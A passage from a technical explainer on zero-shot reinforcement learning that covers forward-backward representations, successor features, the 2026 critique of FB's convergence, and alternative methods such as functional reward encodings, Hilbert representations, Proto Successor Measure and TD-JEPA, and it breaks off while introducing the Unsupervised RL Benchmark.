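The main theorem is that if these policies satisfy the factorisation exactly for every z, then for any bounded reward function r, the policy π_z with z = z_r is optimal. The proof is the same as for universal successor features. By the formula above, F(s, a, z_r)·z_r is the Q-function of this policy for the reward r, and the policy always picks the action that maximises it. The theorem for universal successor features covered only rewards in the span of φ, whereas this one has no such condition and requires only that F and B satisfy the factorisation.

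No trained network is exact, so Touati and Ollivier also bound the loss from an approximate factorisation. If, for a given task, F·B is wrong by at most ε on average over the data, from every starting state and action, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. The error must be very small for this bound to be useful. With γ = 0.98 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 50, and an average error of 0.1 in a quantity that averages 50 already permits a loss of 15. The actual loss can be much smaller, partly because only errors at states and actions within one step of an optimal trajectory matter, as a finer version of the bound shows.

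### A loss that needs no rewards

F and B have to fit the visits of policies that nobody has run, so training cannot simply count visits. It uses the Bellman equation for the successor measure instead. Putting the factorisation into this equation and dividing by ρ(s′) gives

F(s, a, z)·B(s′) = P(s′ | s, a)/ρ(s′) + γ E[ F(s₁, π_z(s₁), z)·B(s′) ]

The natural loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the data. This loss contains the term P/ρ, but the agent has access to neither P nor ρ. In a continuous environment with deterministic dynamics, the term is also zero everywhere except for an infinitely sharp spike at the actual next state, which a randomly chosen s′ would never match exactly.

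Expanding the square solves the problem. As in Q-learning, the right-hand side uses slowly changing copies of the networks, F̄ and B̄, which the algorithm holds fixed while it computes each update. Most of the terms containing P/ρ therefore do not depend on the networks in training and can be dropped. One remains, −2 F(s, a, z)·B(s′) multiplied by P/ρ. Averaging over states s′ from the data with the weight P/ρ is the same as averaging over the states that actually follow s and a, and the recorded transitions contain those states. The loss becomes

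E[ ( F(s, a, z)·B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z)·B̄(s′) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z)·B(s₁) ]

Here (s, a, s₁) is a recorded transition and s′ is an unrelated state from the buffer. The squared part makes predictions about s′ consistent from one step to the next. On its own, it could be minimized by setting F and B to zero everywhere, which would be useless. The other part prevents this by raising the prediction for s₁, the state that came next. The loss doesn't use rewards, and the agent can learn from every transition because each one leads to some state.

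Each update can pair every transition in a batch with the states from all the others. Touati and colleagues use batches of 1,024 transitions, which gives about a million pairs. Touati and Ollivier warn that in large environments the transition and state in most pairs will have little to do with each other, which could make the estimates noisy, though they did not see this problem in their experiments. They also point out that the value of the loss cannot be observed, because the dropped terms are unknown. The person training the agent therefore cannot tell from a loss of −300, for example, how far F and B are from an exact solution.

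### The rest of the training procedure

The loss depends only on the product F·B, so doubling B and halving F does not change it. To fix the scale, the algorithm adds a penalty that pushes the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ towards the d-by-d identity matrix, so that the d components of B become uncorrelated and equal in average size. This penalty is the second part of the Laplacian loss, with B in place of φ. Rotating F and B together still changes neither the loss nor the penalty, so the solution is never unique.

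Normalising B also clarifies the link with successor features. Multiplying both sides of the factorisation by B(s′) and summing over s′ turns the left side into the expected discounted sum of B under the policy, and the right side into F times the average of BBᵀ. When that average is the identity, F is the successor features of B. An FB agent is then an agent with universal successor features in which φ is B and ψ is F, except that a single loss trains both.

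A random z therefore stands for an invented task with reward B(s)·z. Touati and colleagues draw half of the training vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius √d. For the other half, they pick a random state from the buffer and use its B, the task vector for reaching that state. They also add the simplified loss from successor features, applied to F(s, a, z)·z, but it makes only a modest difference.

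When there are only a few discrete actions, the agent can compare F(s, a, z)·z for all of them. Touati and Ollivier did this, and during training they used a softmax policy, which gives better actions a higher probability instead of always picking the best. For continuous actions, the later version uses a policy network, as it does for successor features. This network tends to choose actions whose value F overestimates. To limit this, the algorithm trains two copies of F, uses the lower of their predictions, and adds a little noise to the actions.

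In outline, the procedure is:

```
repeat 1,000,000 times:
    draw transitions (s, a, s1) and unrelated states s' from the buffer
    draw z: half at random on the sphere, half as B(random state)
    a1 = policy(s1, z) + noise
    adjust F and B to reduce
        (F(s,a,z)·B(s') − γ F̄(s1,a1,z)·B̄(s'))² − 2 F(s,a,z)·B(s1)
        + penalty for correlated or unequal components of B
    adjust the policy to increase F(s, policy(s,z), z)·z
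    move F̄ and B̄ slightly towards F and B

when a reward r arrives:  z = average of r(s) B(s) over the data
in each state s:          take the action policy(s, z)
```

### What a limited number of dimensions costs

The theorem guarantees an optimal policy for every reward function if the solution is exact, but 50 numbers are too few to distinguish every reward function. Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact solution exists in a finite environment when d is at least the number of state-action pairs, allowing rewards to depend on actions as well as states. If rewards depend only on the state reached, one dimension per state is enough, which still amounts to storing the full table. In a continuous environment, no finite d gives an exact solution, and they call their theorem "somewhat spurious" there.

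With a smaller d, if B is fixed and F fits the successor measures as well as B allows, the agent behaves optimally for the reward in the span of B that is closest to the given reward r. The bound on its loss is the same as for successor features. With d = 50, the guarantee of exact optimality therefore covers only a 50-dimensional family of rewards, just as it does for successor features with 50 basic features. Touati and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the two methods differ less than they appear to. FB still has a practical advantage, since one can raise d without inventing a new feature or a new criterion for learning one.

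The agent loses any detail of the reward that lies outside the span. In a small maze, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, because the compressed reward was spread over the neighbouring cells. With d = 75, the values were much sharper. However, more dimensions also make F harder to learn. Di Ventura and colleagues computed the errors exactly in a grid of four rooms. As d rose, the error from the imperfect factorisation fell, while the error in learning F across tasks grew. The total error stayed similar to that of the successor-feature methods.

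One remedy is to leave irrelevant parts of the state out of B's input. If future rewards will depend only on an agent's position, B can take just the position, while F still takes the full state. The agent then only has to predict where it will be, and can optimise any function of position, linear or not, that d dimensions can represent. Touati and Ollivier trained an agent this way in the video game Ms. Pacman, giving F the screen's pixels and B only two coordinates. About 100 dimensions were enough for navigation.

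*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) changes how the reward is compressed into the task vector z. In the standard method, z is a linear function of the reward, so the task vector for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their task vectors. The auto-regressive method computes z in blocks. The first block, z₁, is the average of r(s)B₁(s). The features for the next block, B₂(s, z₁), take the first block as an input, so they can depend on the kind of task. For example, if z₁ indicates that the reward is in the left-hand room, B₂ can represent details of that room. This makes z a non-linear function of the reward, and the same number of dimensions can distinguish more tasks. The agent still only computes averages, one block after another, and Di Ventura and colleagues list the method among those that extract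 a policy instantly.

### Why long-run visits compress well

Fifty dimensions would approximate the table of visits poorly if the table had no structure. Any table has a best approximation of a given rank, where the rank is the number of dimensions F and B need to reproduce that approximation. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether the table describes single steps or long-run visits.

In most physical systems, one step changes very little. A robot's joints barely move in a fiftieth of a second, so the table of one-step transitions is close to the identity matrix, in which every state leads only to itself. The identity matrix has no good low-rank approximation, because each state needs its own dimension. After many steps, the starting state matters less. In environments where the agent keeps moving around the whole space, the distribution of later states approaches the same equilibrium from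 every starting state, so the rows of the many-step table become nearly identical and the table approaches rank one.

Touati and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk on a ring of 100 states, where an agent moves left or right with equal probability. The sine and cosine waves are eigenfunctions, as before, so one step multiplies each wave by a constant. Summing the discounted values over all later steps multiplies it by a different constant.

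| Times the wave goes round the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor after one step | 1 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Factor for all later steps, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 83.5 | 55.7 | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

After one step, the first four factors are nearly equal, which gives little reason to keep one wave over another. Over the long run, they differ by a factor of six, and the fast waves nearly vanish. The constant and the ten slowest pairs of waves, 21 dimensions in total, account for 99.8% of the long-run table's total squared size. For the one-step table, the best 21 dimensions account for about 40%.

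This also explains which rewards FB represents well. FB keeps the slow patterns, such as which part of a building the agent is in, and blurs the fast ones. Touati and Ollivier think this is a reasonable bias for an agent that knows nothing about its future tasks. However, the calculation covers a single policy, while B has to work for every policy in the family at once. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that they have no rigorous result that training finds the right patterns in that case.

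### The 2026 critique

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, ask when exact representations exist and whether training finds them. They prove the converse of the earlier result. If the table covers visits to state-action pairs and includes the current pair, it is always invertible, so its rank equals the number of pairs. The product of F and B has rank at most d. An exact representation therefore needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, or infinitely many in a continuous environment.

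They also prove that with fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. In that case, the average of r(s)B(s) is zero for some non-zero reward function, so the task vector is zero and the agent predicts a value of zero for every action. Multiplying this reward by a million makes the true values a million times larger but leaves the prediction at zero, so the error has no upper limit. One example is the reward for the two opposite goals on the ring, whose task vectors cancelled.

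This result is less serious than it sounds, because the error grows without limit only because the reward does, and rescaling a reward changes neither the best policy nor the share of the possible return that the agent misses. The bigger problem in practice is that the agent can't respond to some tasks, and Touati and Ollivier had already written in 2021 that "any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0". The critique applies more fairly to the abstract and conclusion of their paper, where they claim near-optimal policies for any reward specified afterwards, which is impossible with a finite d.

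The argument about convergence is the more original part of the critique. When an agent evaluates one fixed policy, repeated Bellman updates provably converge. Each update shrinks the largest gap between any two estimates of the values to at most γ times its size, so all estimates approach the same answer. An update with this property is called a contraction. Ordinary Q-learning for the best policy, in its exact form, is also a contraction even though its policy keeps changing, because the values determine the policy.

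In FB, the product F·B does not determine the policy. Rotating the outputs of F and B in the same way leaves every inner product F·B unchanged, so the original and rotated versions make identical predictions about future visits. But the policy depends on F·z, and z has not rotated, so the two versions may choose different actions. Their next updates then evaluate different policies and produce different predictions. Because the gap between their predictions has grown from zero, the update is not a contraction. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the usual convergence proof fails, but whether training still converges is an open problem.

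Touati and Ollivier had noticed a related difficulty. If one action has a reward of 1 and the reward for another rises from just below 1 to just above it, the best achievable value barely changes, but the states the agent goes on to visit may change completely. F therefore has to jump as z crosses certain boundaries, which is awkward for a neural network because its output changes smoothly with its input. Touati and Ollivier also could not prove that training finds good solutions, even in simple cases where a few dimensions are enough for reaching every goal.

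### An experiment with three states

Zheng and colleagues tested FB in practice by training it in an environment with the same layout as the earlier three-state example, where the agent can stay put or move permanently to one of two other states. They removed most of the usual sources of error. The representation had nine dimensions, one for each state-action pair, so errors could not come from having too few dimensions. At each update, they calculated the exact visit counts for the current policies instead of estimating them from transitions. They trained for 100,000 steps with each of eight random seeds.

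FB did not reach an exact solution. The squared error in the predicted visit ratios levelled off at about 0.04. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned and optimal policies, which is zero when two policies are identical, was about 0.01. If every reward doubles and then rises by a constant, correct values must also double and rise by a constant. Zheng and colleagues tested this property and found that FB's predictions violated it with an error of about 10⁻⁴. They regard this as key evidence that the method does not converge to the optimal values.

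Zheng and colleagues scale the visit ratios to average 1, and by their formula the 0.04 is a total over 81 entries, so a typical entry is off by about 0.02. A divergence of 0.01 is roughly the difference between choosing an action 50% of the time and choosing it 57% of the time. These policies are good but not optimal. The errors are troubling because they persisted in an environment with only three states, where theory allowed an exact solution.

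For comparison, they trained a variant that learns the visits of one fixed policy, and all its errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. This comparison overstates the effect of the circular dependence between F, B and the policy. The variant only had to fit one fixed table of 81 numbers, by adjusting two matrices directly. FB had to train small neural networks to output the right numbers for every possible task vector, including the jumps between policies. FB's policies were also softmax policies, with a different degree of randomness in training and in evaluation, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent always takes the best action. The comparison alone does not show how much of FB's error comes from each of these.

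### Learning from one policy only

The variant, called one-step FB, makes two changes to the algorithm. F no longer takes z as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the recorded data instead of the policy being trained. F and B therefore learn the successor measure of the behaviour policy, which collected the data. This target is fixed, so the circular dependence disappears. Given a reward function, the agent computes z = E[r(s)B(s)] as before and picks the action with the highest F(s, a)·z. For continuous actions, it trains a policy network in advance to pick such actions for many values of z, with an added term that keeps them close to those in the data.

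Touati and colleagues had tested a similar method among their ten ways to learn basic features. They factorised the behaviour policy's successor measure, used the backward part as φ, and then trained universal successor features on it. One-step FB skips the last stage, in which an ordinary zero-shot agent learns how its new policies will behave.

One-step FB improves on the behaviour policy only once, so it can miss any plan whose early steps are worthwhile only if the later steps are also better than those in the data. Suppose that in state A, the agent can go left for a reward of 3, which ends the episode, or go right to state B for no immediate reward. State B has ten buttons, one of which gives a reward of 10 while the other nine give nothing. The behaviour policy presses buttons at random, earning 1 on average, so with γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under that policy. One-step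 FB therefore goes left. But the same agent would press the correct button if it started in state B, which makes going right worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. To discover this, the agent would have to evaluate its improved policy and then improve it again.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies may be sub-optimal when a task needs several improvements, but one-step FB did better than FB on average in their tests. This is less surprising if the behaviour policy is already fairly competent, or if good behaviour for the new task is similar to what is in the data. Predictions for the behaviour policy are then close to those the agent needs, and accurate predictions for that policy can be more useful than poor ones for the optimal policy. Ollivier's theory of the best features involves the same trade-off, since it penalises departures from a reference policy. In the button example, a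 behaviour policy that pressed the correct button 40% of the time would have been enough for the agent to go right, since going right would then be worth 3.6, compared with 3 for going left.

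## Other ways to train the policies and features

Successor features and FB both predict where a policy will lead and turn that prediction into a value once the reward is known. Di Ventura and colleagues call such methods compositional because they assemble the Q-function from parts. A direct method instead uses ordinary Q-learning on many invented tasks to train one network, Q(s, a, z), to output the best achievable value for the task z. Goal-conditioned agents are the simplest case, with the goal as z.

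A direct method doesn't have to express values as inner products, so its Q-function can depend on z in any way a network can represent. But it can learn only from rewards, so its designers have to decide which rewards to invent and how to compress them into z. Most compositional methods require the same decision, though less visibly.

### Training on sampled reward functions

In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) draw random reward functions, train a network to compress each one into a task vector, and then train a policy to maximise the reward that the vector represents.

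The compression works on samples. An encoder network receives 32 states from the data, each with its reward, and outputs z. A decoder network receives z and a different state, and predicts the reward there. Both networks train together to reduce

Σ ( r(s) − r̂(s, z) )² + β · KL( z ‖ noise )

where r̂ is the decoder's prediction and the sum covers eight states that the encoder did not receive. To predict those rewards, z has to capture the pattern of the reward function, since a memorised list of samples would not help. The KL term measures how far the encoder's output is from pure random noise. It discourages the encoder from storing details that don't improve the predictions.

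Once the encoder has converged, Frans and colleagues freeze it and train Q(s, a, z) and a policy on new randomly drawn reward functions. They found that freezing the encoder was important for accurate values, because otherwise the same z would represent different tasks as training went on. To specify a new task, a user labels 32 states with their rewards and runs the encoder once. Because the encoder is not linear, the task vectors of two rewards don't necessarily cancel the way those of the two opposite goals on the ring did.

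The random rewards are drawn from a distribution called the prior. It can't consist of completely random functions, because a function can't be compressed if its values at different states are unrelated. Frans and colleagues use three kinds of reward in equal parts: reaching a random state, a random weighted sum of the state variables with most weights set to zero, and the output of a small neural network with random weights. To test how much the choice of prior matters, they also trained agents on parts of this mixture, with the same training budget, and tested them on a four-legged robot in a maze.

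| Rewards used in training | Reaching goals | Moving in a given direction | Following paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66 | 7 | 8 |
| Weighted sums only | 6 | 56 | 51 |
| Random networks only | 24 | −7 | 65 |
| All three | 49 | 55 | 64 |

Scores go up to 100, and a negative score means the robot moved the wrong way on average. An agent that had practised only goals could hardly move in a requested direction, and one that had practised only weighted sums could hardly reach a goal. The poor result for random networks is more surprising, because a large enough network can approximate any reward function. Evidently, it is not enough that a prior could produce a task if it rarely produces anything similar. The mixture avoids these failures, but it is worse at reaching goals than the agent that practised only goals.

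Frans and colleagues acknowledge that their prior is "somewhat ad hoc" and that nobody knows whether a generally best one exists. In two other environments, a simulated cheetah and a two-legged walker, the test rewards depended on quantities such as speed and torso height, so the researchers helped the encoder by adding these quantities to its data. This is sensible, but it relies on knowing what the tasks will be about.

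### Using travel time as distance

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, derive the training tasks from the layout of the environment instead. They learn a map φ that places every state in a space where straight-line distance equals travel time:

‖ φ(s) − φ(g) ‖ = the fewest steps in which an agent can get from s to g

A Hilbert space is a space with well-defined lengths and angles. In practice, the method uses ordinary Euclidean space with a limited number of coordinates. On this map, two spots on opposite sides of a wall are far apart.

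The algorithm can learn the map from recorded transitions because travel times obey a Bellman equation. If a step from s to s₁ lies on the shortest route to g, the distance from s is one more than the distance from s₁. The algorithm therefore compares ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ with 1 + γ‖φ(s₁) − φ(g)‖ for many transitions and goals. Most recorded steps are not on the shortest route, and they make g look farther away than it is. To correct for this, the loss penalises overestimates of the distance more heavily than underestimates.

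An exact map often doesn't exist. If a door opens only one way, going there and coming back take different times, but a straight line has the same length in both directions. Even a ring of four states, numbered 0 to 3, has no exact map. States 0 and 2 are two steps apart, and states 1 and 3 are each one step from both, so the map would have to put states 1 and 3 at the same point, halfway between 0 and 2. But states 1 and 3 are two steps apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge these problems and note that they use the map only to define training tasks, not to read off values.

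Each training task is a direction on the map. For a random vector z of length 1, the reward for a step is (φ(s₁) − φ(s))·z, which is the distance the step covers in the direction z. This looks unlike the rewards that successor features use, but for a trajectory that never ends, the discounted total can be rearranged:

Σ γᵗ ( φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t) )·z = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ φ(s_{t+1})·z − φ(s₀)·z

The last term depends only on where the agent starts. The best policy for the directional reward is therefore also the best policy for the ordinary reward φ(s)·z. Di Ventura and colleagues class Hilbert representations as a direct method, but the policies are the ones that universal successor features would learn with φ as the basic features, so the novelty is in the choice of φ.

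This choice suits navigation. If the map is exact, the shortest route to a goal g is a straight line of unit steps, which an agent follows by always heading for φ(g). It has to recompute the direction as it moves, because a policy with a fixed z would continue past the goal to whichever state lies farthest in that direction. For other rewards, the agent finds z by regressing the reward onto the differences φ(s₁) − φ(s).

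### Searching over visit counts

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, avoid inventing rewards at all. They prove that the visit counts of every possible policy are affine combinations of the same basis functions, which means a fixed part plus a weighted sum:

M(s, a, s′) = ( Φ(s, a, s′)·y + b(s, a, s′) ) ρ(s′)

Only the list of weights y depends on the policy. Φ and b depend on the environment.

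The three-state environment shows why this works. Whatever policy the agent follows from state 0, even a random one, its discounted visits add up to 10 and have the form

(10, 0, 0) + y₁ (−1, 1, 0) + y₂ (−1, 0, 1)

where y₁ and y₂ are the visits to states 1 and 2. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the total value is 20 − y₁ − 2y₂. Finding the best policy now means choosing two numbers. Without further conditions, y₁ = −1,000 would give a value of 1,020, but it would describe an agent that visits state 1 minus a thousand times. The agent must therefore look for the best y among those that make no count negative. The answer is y₁ = y₂ = 0, which is the policy of staying in state 0 forever.

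Maximising a weighted sum under conditions of this kind is called linear programming. Standard methods solve small cases efficiently, but a large environment has too many counts to check one by one. According to Di Ventura and colleagues, the practical algorithm replaces the strict conditions with a penalty for negative counts, and uses transitions from the data in place of the unknown distribution of starting states and actions.

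During training, the agent learns the visit counts of many arbitrary policies, each with its own y. These policies don't change in response to the agent's predictions, so training avoids the circular dependence that Zheng and colleagues criticised in FB. One-step FB avoids it too, but learns about only one policy. Proto Successor Measure has to run a search for every new reward, and it works this way only with a limited set of discrete actions. With continuous actions, it learns only basic features, and the policies come from universal successor features trained on invented rewards.

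Agarwal and colleagues write that their approach can produce the optimal policy for any reward function, but a short y limits it, just as a short z limits FB. In an environment with n states and k actions, the visits to the nk state-action pairs from one starting point must satisfy n equations. This leaves n(k − 1) free values, or 312 for a grid of 104 cells with four moves, and an agent with fewer weights than that has to leave out some behaviours.

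### Learning features by predicting them

TD-JEPA, which Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues proposed in 2026, trains the basic features and the successor features together instead of in two stages. As Di Ventura and colleagues describe it, a network T takes φ(s), an action and a task vector, and trains together with φ to reduce

‖ T(φ(s), a, z) − φ̄(s₁) − γ T̄(φ̄(s₁), a₁, z) ‖²

where the bars again mark slowly changing copies and a₁ is the action that π_z takes in s₁. This is the loss for universal successor features, except that T sees the state only through φ. The features therefore have to contain whatever T needs to predict their own future values.

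Like the first part of the Laplacian loss, this loss has a trivial solution when used alone, called collapse, in which φ and T output zero everywhere. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, studied collapse in a simpler method that predicts only the next few states and needs no policies or task vectors. It encodes a recorded state as φ(s₀), predicts the next state's features from φ(s₀) and the recorded action, and repeats this from each new prediction for five steps. The loss is the total squared difference between the predicted and actual features.

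To prevent collapse, methods usually compute the actual features with a slowly changing copy of φ that is not adjusted directly. Jajoo and colleagues found that this prevented complete collapse, but the features of different states still became more alike as training went on. They argue that this reduces the span of φ, and with it the range of tasks. Strictly, features can become very similar without any reward leaving the span. But if a feature varies only between 1.00 and 1.01, a reward that depends on the variation needs a very large weight, which magnifies every error in the predictions.

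To remedy this, they rescale φ(s) to a fixed length for every state and add, with a weight λ, the penalty that FB uses to keep the components of B uncorrelated and equal in average size. The penalty mainly fixes the scale in FB, but this method depends on it. Even a small weight, λ = 0.01, stopped the features from becoming more alike and significantly improved returns, and λ = 1 worked best. φ is then kept fixed while the agent uses it to learn successor features and policies.

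Jajoo and colleagues also prove that accurate prediction leads to good control, under strong assumptions. The reward and the learned values must be linear in φ, and the data must cover the states and actions that the optimal policy would use. With γ = 0.98, rewards of at most 1 and a coverage factor of 1, a loss of 0.0001 guarantees only that the policy's return is within about 25 of the optimum, and the highest possible return is 50. The theorem explains why the penalty helps, but its guarantee is too loose to explain how well the method does in practice.

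The simpler method has a more practical advantage when the data contain a narrow range of actions. FB learns its features by predicting what its own policies would do, and those policies may choose actions that aren't in the data. The simpler method learns its features only from recorded actions, and it did better than the more complex methods on five of six narrow datasets. Its policies, which it learns later, may still choose actions that aren't in the data, so for these datasets Jajoo and colleagues had to add a term that keeps the policies close to the recorded behaviour.

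### Choosing which tasks to practise

Once φ is fixed, the agent still needs task vectors to practise on, and most methods draw at least some of them evenly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this wastes most of the training. An agent's body and surroundings limit what it can do, so the successor features of its possible policies may vary in only a few of the d directions. A random z is then nearly at right angles to those few directions, and every policy earns almost the same reward.

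They make this precise by asking how much the expected return differs between policies. If z is a random vector of length 1, the variance of the return across policies is on average

( λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d ) / d

where λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the policies' successor features along d perpendicular directions. Suppose that behaviour varies in five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The average variance of the return is 0.1 with 50 dimensions and 0.005 with 1,000.

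Multiplying z by a constant would restore the shrinking total without changing the best policy, and Touati and colleagues do use longer vectors in higher dimensions. But rescaling doesn't change the proportion of z's squared length that falls in the five useful directions, which averages only 0.5% with 1,000 dimensions. The rest of z multiplies components of the successor features that no policy can change, so any error in the network's predictions of them only adds noise.

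Bendib and colleagues therefore take their task vectors from the data. They pick a random stretch of a recorded trajectory, add up its discounted features and scale the result to length 1. Of all task vectors of that length, this one gives the recorded stretch the highest reward. They fit a smooth distribution to many such vectors and draw the training tasks from it, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Across seven ways of learning features, performance rose by 20% on average. The difference was largest in high dimensions. With 750 or more dimensions, agents trained on evenly spread tasks almost failed in two of the three environments, while agents trained on tasks drawn from the data still performed well. Mixing evenly spread tasks back in generally made performance worse.

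Borsa and colleagues found that an agent should practise a broad range of tasks, and these results suggest that the range should be broad in *behaviour*. However, what the agent can be asked to do then depends on the data. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that feasible but rarely recorded behaviours may be under-represented. Tasks that involve prohibitions could also be missing. For example, if the basic features count balls and hats, every recorded trajectory has non-negative totals, so its task vector never penalises hats. This is less of a problem with learned features, which usually take both signs, but the experiments covered only standard locomotion tasks such as walking, running and jumping, which resemble the behaviour in the data.

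### Optimising average performance directly

All these methods train on a substitute for what their users want, which is good average performance on future tasks. Ollivier shows that an agent can train for average performance itself, provided that someone states a prior β over reward functions. The quantity to maximise is

E over r from β [ discounted total reward r collected by π_z ], where z is the task vector computed from r

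This appears to require drawing reward functions and testing policies on them, as functional reward encodings do. For some priors there is a shortcut. Take the white-noise prior, which gives every state an independent, normally distributed reward, and let the agent compute z by linear regression onto φ. The best policy for a given z is optimal for the average of the reward functions that share it, and under white noise that average is φ(s)·z, because the features carry no information about the rest of the reward. The performance therefore becomes

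1/(1 − γ) × E[ φ(s)·z ]

where s is a state that π_z visits. The vector z comes from a normal distribution with covariance C⁻¹, where C is the average of φφᵀ over the data. The reward function has disappeared from the formula. This matters in continuous environments, where nobody could draw a white-noise reward function in the first place.

The formula suggests a simple training loop that draws z, improves π_z for the reward φ(s)·z, estimates which states π_z visits, and adjusts φ to increase φ(s)·z at those states. Simply scaling up φ doesn't increase φ(s)·z, because doubling φ halves the typical size of z.

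*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* had already introduced almost the same loop for another purpose. Its method, VISR, combines successor features with skill discovery. The features are meant to make it possible to infer which z the agent is following from the states it visits. VISR's loss differs from Ollivier's only in how it scales φ and z, so VISR, though based on information theory, comes close to maximising average performance on random rewards. The result also justifies the regression step in ordinary successor features, which is the best use of z if rewards are white noise but generally not under other priors.

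Ollivier then works out the best feature for the simplest case, in which the agent has only one feature and can jump from any state to any other. This feature is positive at one state, negative at another and zero everywhere else. The agent therefore compares the rewards at those two states, goes to the better one and ignores all other states.

This feature beats a more reasonable-looking one because precise knowledge of two states is more valuable than vague knowledge of many. Suppose there are 100 states, with independent rewards that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The better of two states has an average reward of 0.56. An alternative feature could be +1 in half of the states and −1 in the other half, so that z indicates which half has the higher average reward. But averages over 50 random rewards hardly differ, so a state in the better half has an average reward of only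 0.08.

The same form of feature is best for any normally distributed prior, including those that give neighbouring states similar rewards. The only effect of that similarity is that the two chosen states are farther apart, because looking at two neighbours would give the agent nearly the same information. The result also holds approximately in any environment where the agent can reach every state and stay there, if γ is close to 1.

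This feature would work very badly for an agent that has to reach goals, because any goal outside the two chosen states gives z = 0. If all tasks are goals, a far better single feature gives every state a different number, so that z identifies the goal exactly. But that feature is nearly useless for white noise rewards. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, the same features were best for both kinds of task, but only because a penalty kept every policy close to a reference policy. Without the penalty, the best features depend on the prior over tasks.

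A claim that an agent can do "any task" therefore always depends on an unstated prior over tasks. A short task vector has to represent some different reward functions identically, and a choice that helps with one set of tasks harms another. Park and colleagues also write that any finite task representation has to trade off some tasks for others. Their method favours rewards that vary steadily with travel time, and Bendib and colleagues favour what the data already show. FB has no explicit distribution of tasks, but it prioritises rewards that reflect long-run movement. Ollivier comments that there is no reason to expect FB to be optimal if the prior is known.

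Optimising for a stated prior isn't always a good idea. The two-state feature is exactly optimal for its prior, but hardly anybody would want to use it. Ollivier recommends mixing priors. This is easy to do because the average performance for a mixture is the weighted average of the performances for its parts, so training can alternate between them. The paper provides algorithms but no experiments, and Ollivier says it is unclear how far mixing would reduce the narrowness. Frans and colleagues got encouraging results from mixing goals with smoother rewards, but they used a different method.

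### Trading one error for another

Di Ventura and colleagues offer a way to compare these methods by splitting an agent's loss into three parts:

loss ≤ C₁ × inference error + C₂ × reward error + C₃ × approximation error

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. Inference error arises when the agent can't extract the best policy even from a perfectly learned representation, for example because it has stored only a few policies. Reward error is the part of the reward function that the task vector fails to express. Approximation error is the gap between the ideal representation and the one that the agent actually learned.

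The table sorts the errors that they computed in the grid of four rooms into these parts.

| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policies with generalised policy improvement | Grows with d if the number of policies stays the same | Falls to zero | Small |
| Universal successor features | None | Falls to zero | Larger, and grows with d |
| Forward-backward | Falls with d | None | Larger, and grows with d |

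The stored policies have a small approximation error because each one has its own successor features, so the agent doesn't have to generalise between tasks. But their inference error grows as d rises, because the same few policies have to cover a larger space of tasks. Universal successor features have less inference error but more approximation error. FB has no reward error by definition, since it makes no assumption about the form of the reward. The details that its d dimensions can't express count as inference error instead. The total error was similar for all three.

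Direct methods have no inference error of this kind, but they face the same trade-off. If an encoder maps two reward functions to the same z, both must share one Q-function. The more the encoder compresses, the more the correct Q-functions for rewards that share a z can differ.

The decomposition also shows which kind of error results when real tasks differ from the training tasks. With universal successor features and FB, the result is approximation error, because the network is evaluated at a z far from those it was trained on, while with stored policies it is inference error, because none of them suits the new task.

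Di Ventura and colleagues measured these errors on one small grid, using simple fitted models instead of the neural networks that real agents need, so the relative sizes of the errors could differ elsewhere. They also did not measure the direct methods, Proto Successor Measure or TD-JEPA. The comparison also has its own prior over rewards, because every test reward was a smooth bump around a single goal.

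## How the methods compare in tests

Researchers train several methods on the same recorded data, give them the same tasks and compare the rewards they collect. These tests use simulated robots because exact errors on a small grid do not show how well an agent will control one. FB has done well in most of these comparisons, but both the ranking of the methods and the scores of any single method vary from paper to paper.

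### The standard tests

The Unsupervised RL Benchmark takes its bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of physics simulations. Walker has two legs, moves in a vertical plane, and has to stand, walk, run and flip. Cheetah also moves in a vertical plane and has to walk and run forwards and backwards. Quadruped has four legs, moves in three dimensions, and has to stand, walk, run and jump. Its state consists of 78 numbers, and the agent chooses 12 numbers as its action at each step. The rewards for these three bodies are dense, so the agent earns something for partial success. For example, Cheetah's reward for running rises in proportion to its speed, up to 10 metres per second. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the highest possible return is 1,000. A fourth body, the robot arm Jaco, has to reach one of four positions. Its reward is sparse, which means that it earns something only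 when it succeeds.

The data come from ExORL, a collection of replay buffers that exploration algorithms filled without being given a task. Each buffer is named after its algorithm: RND, APS or Proto (unrelated to Proto Successor Measure).

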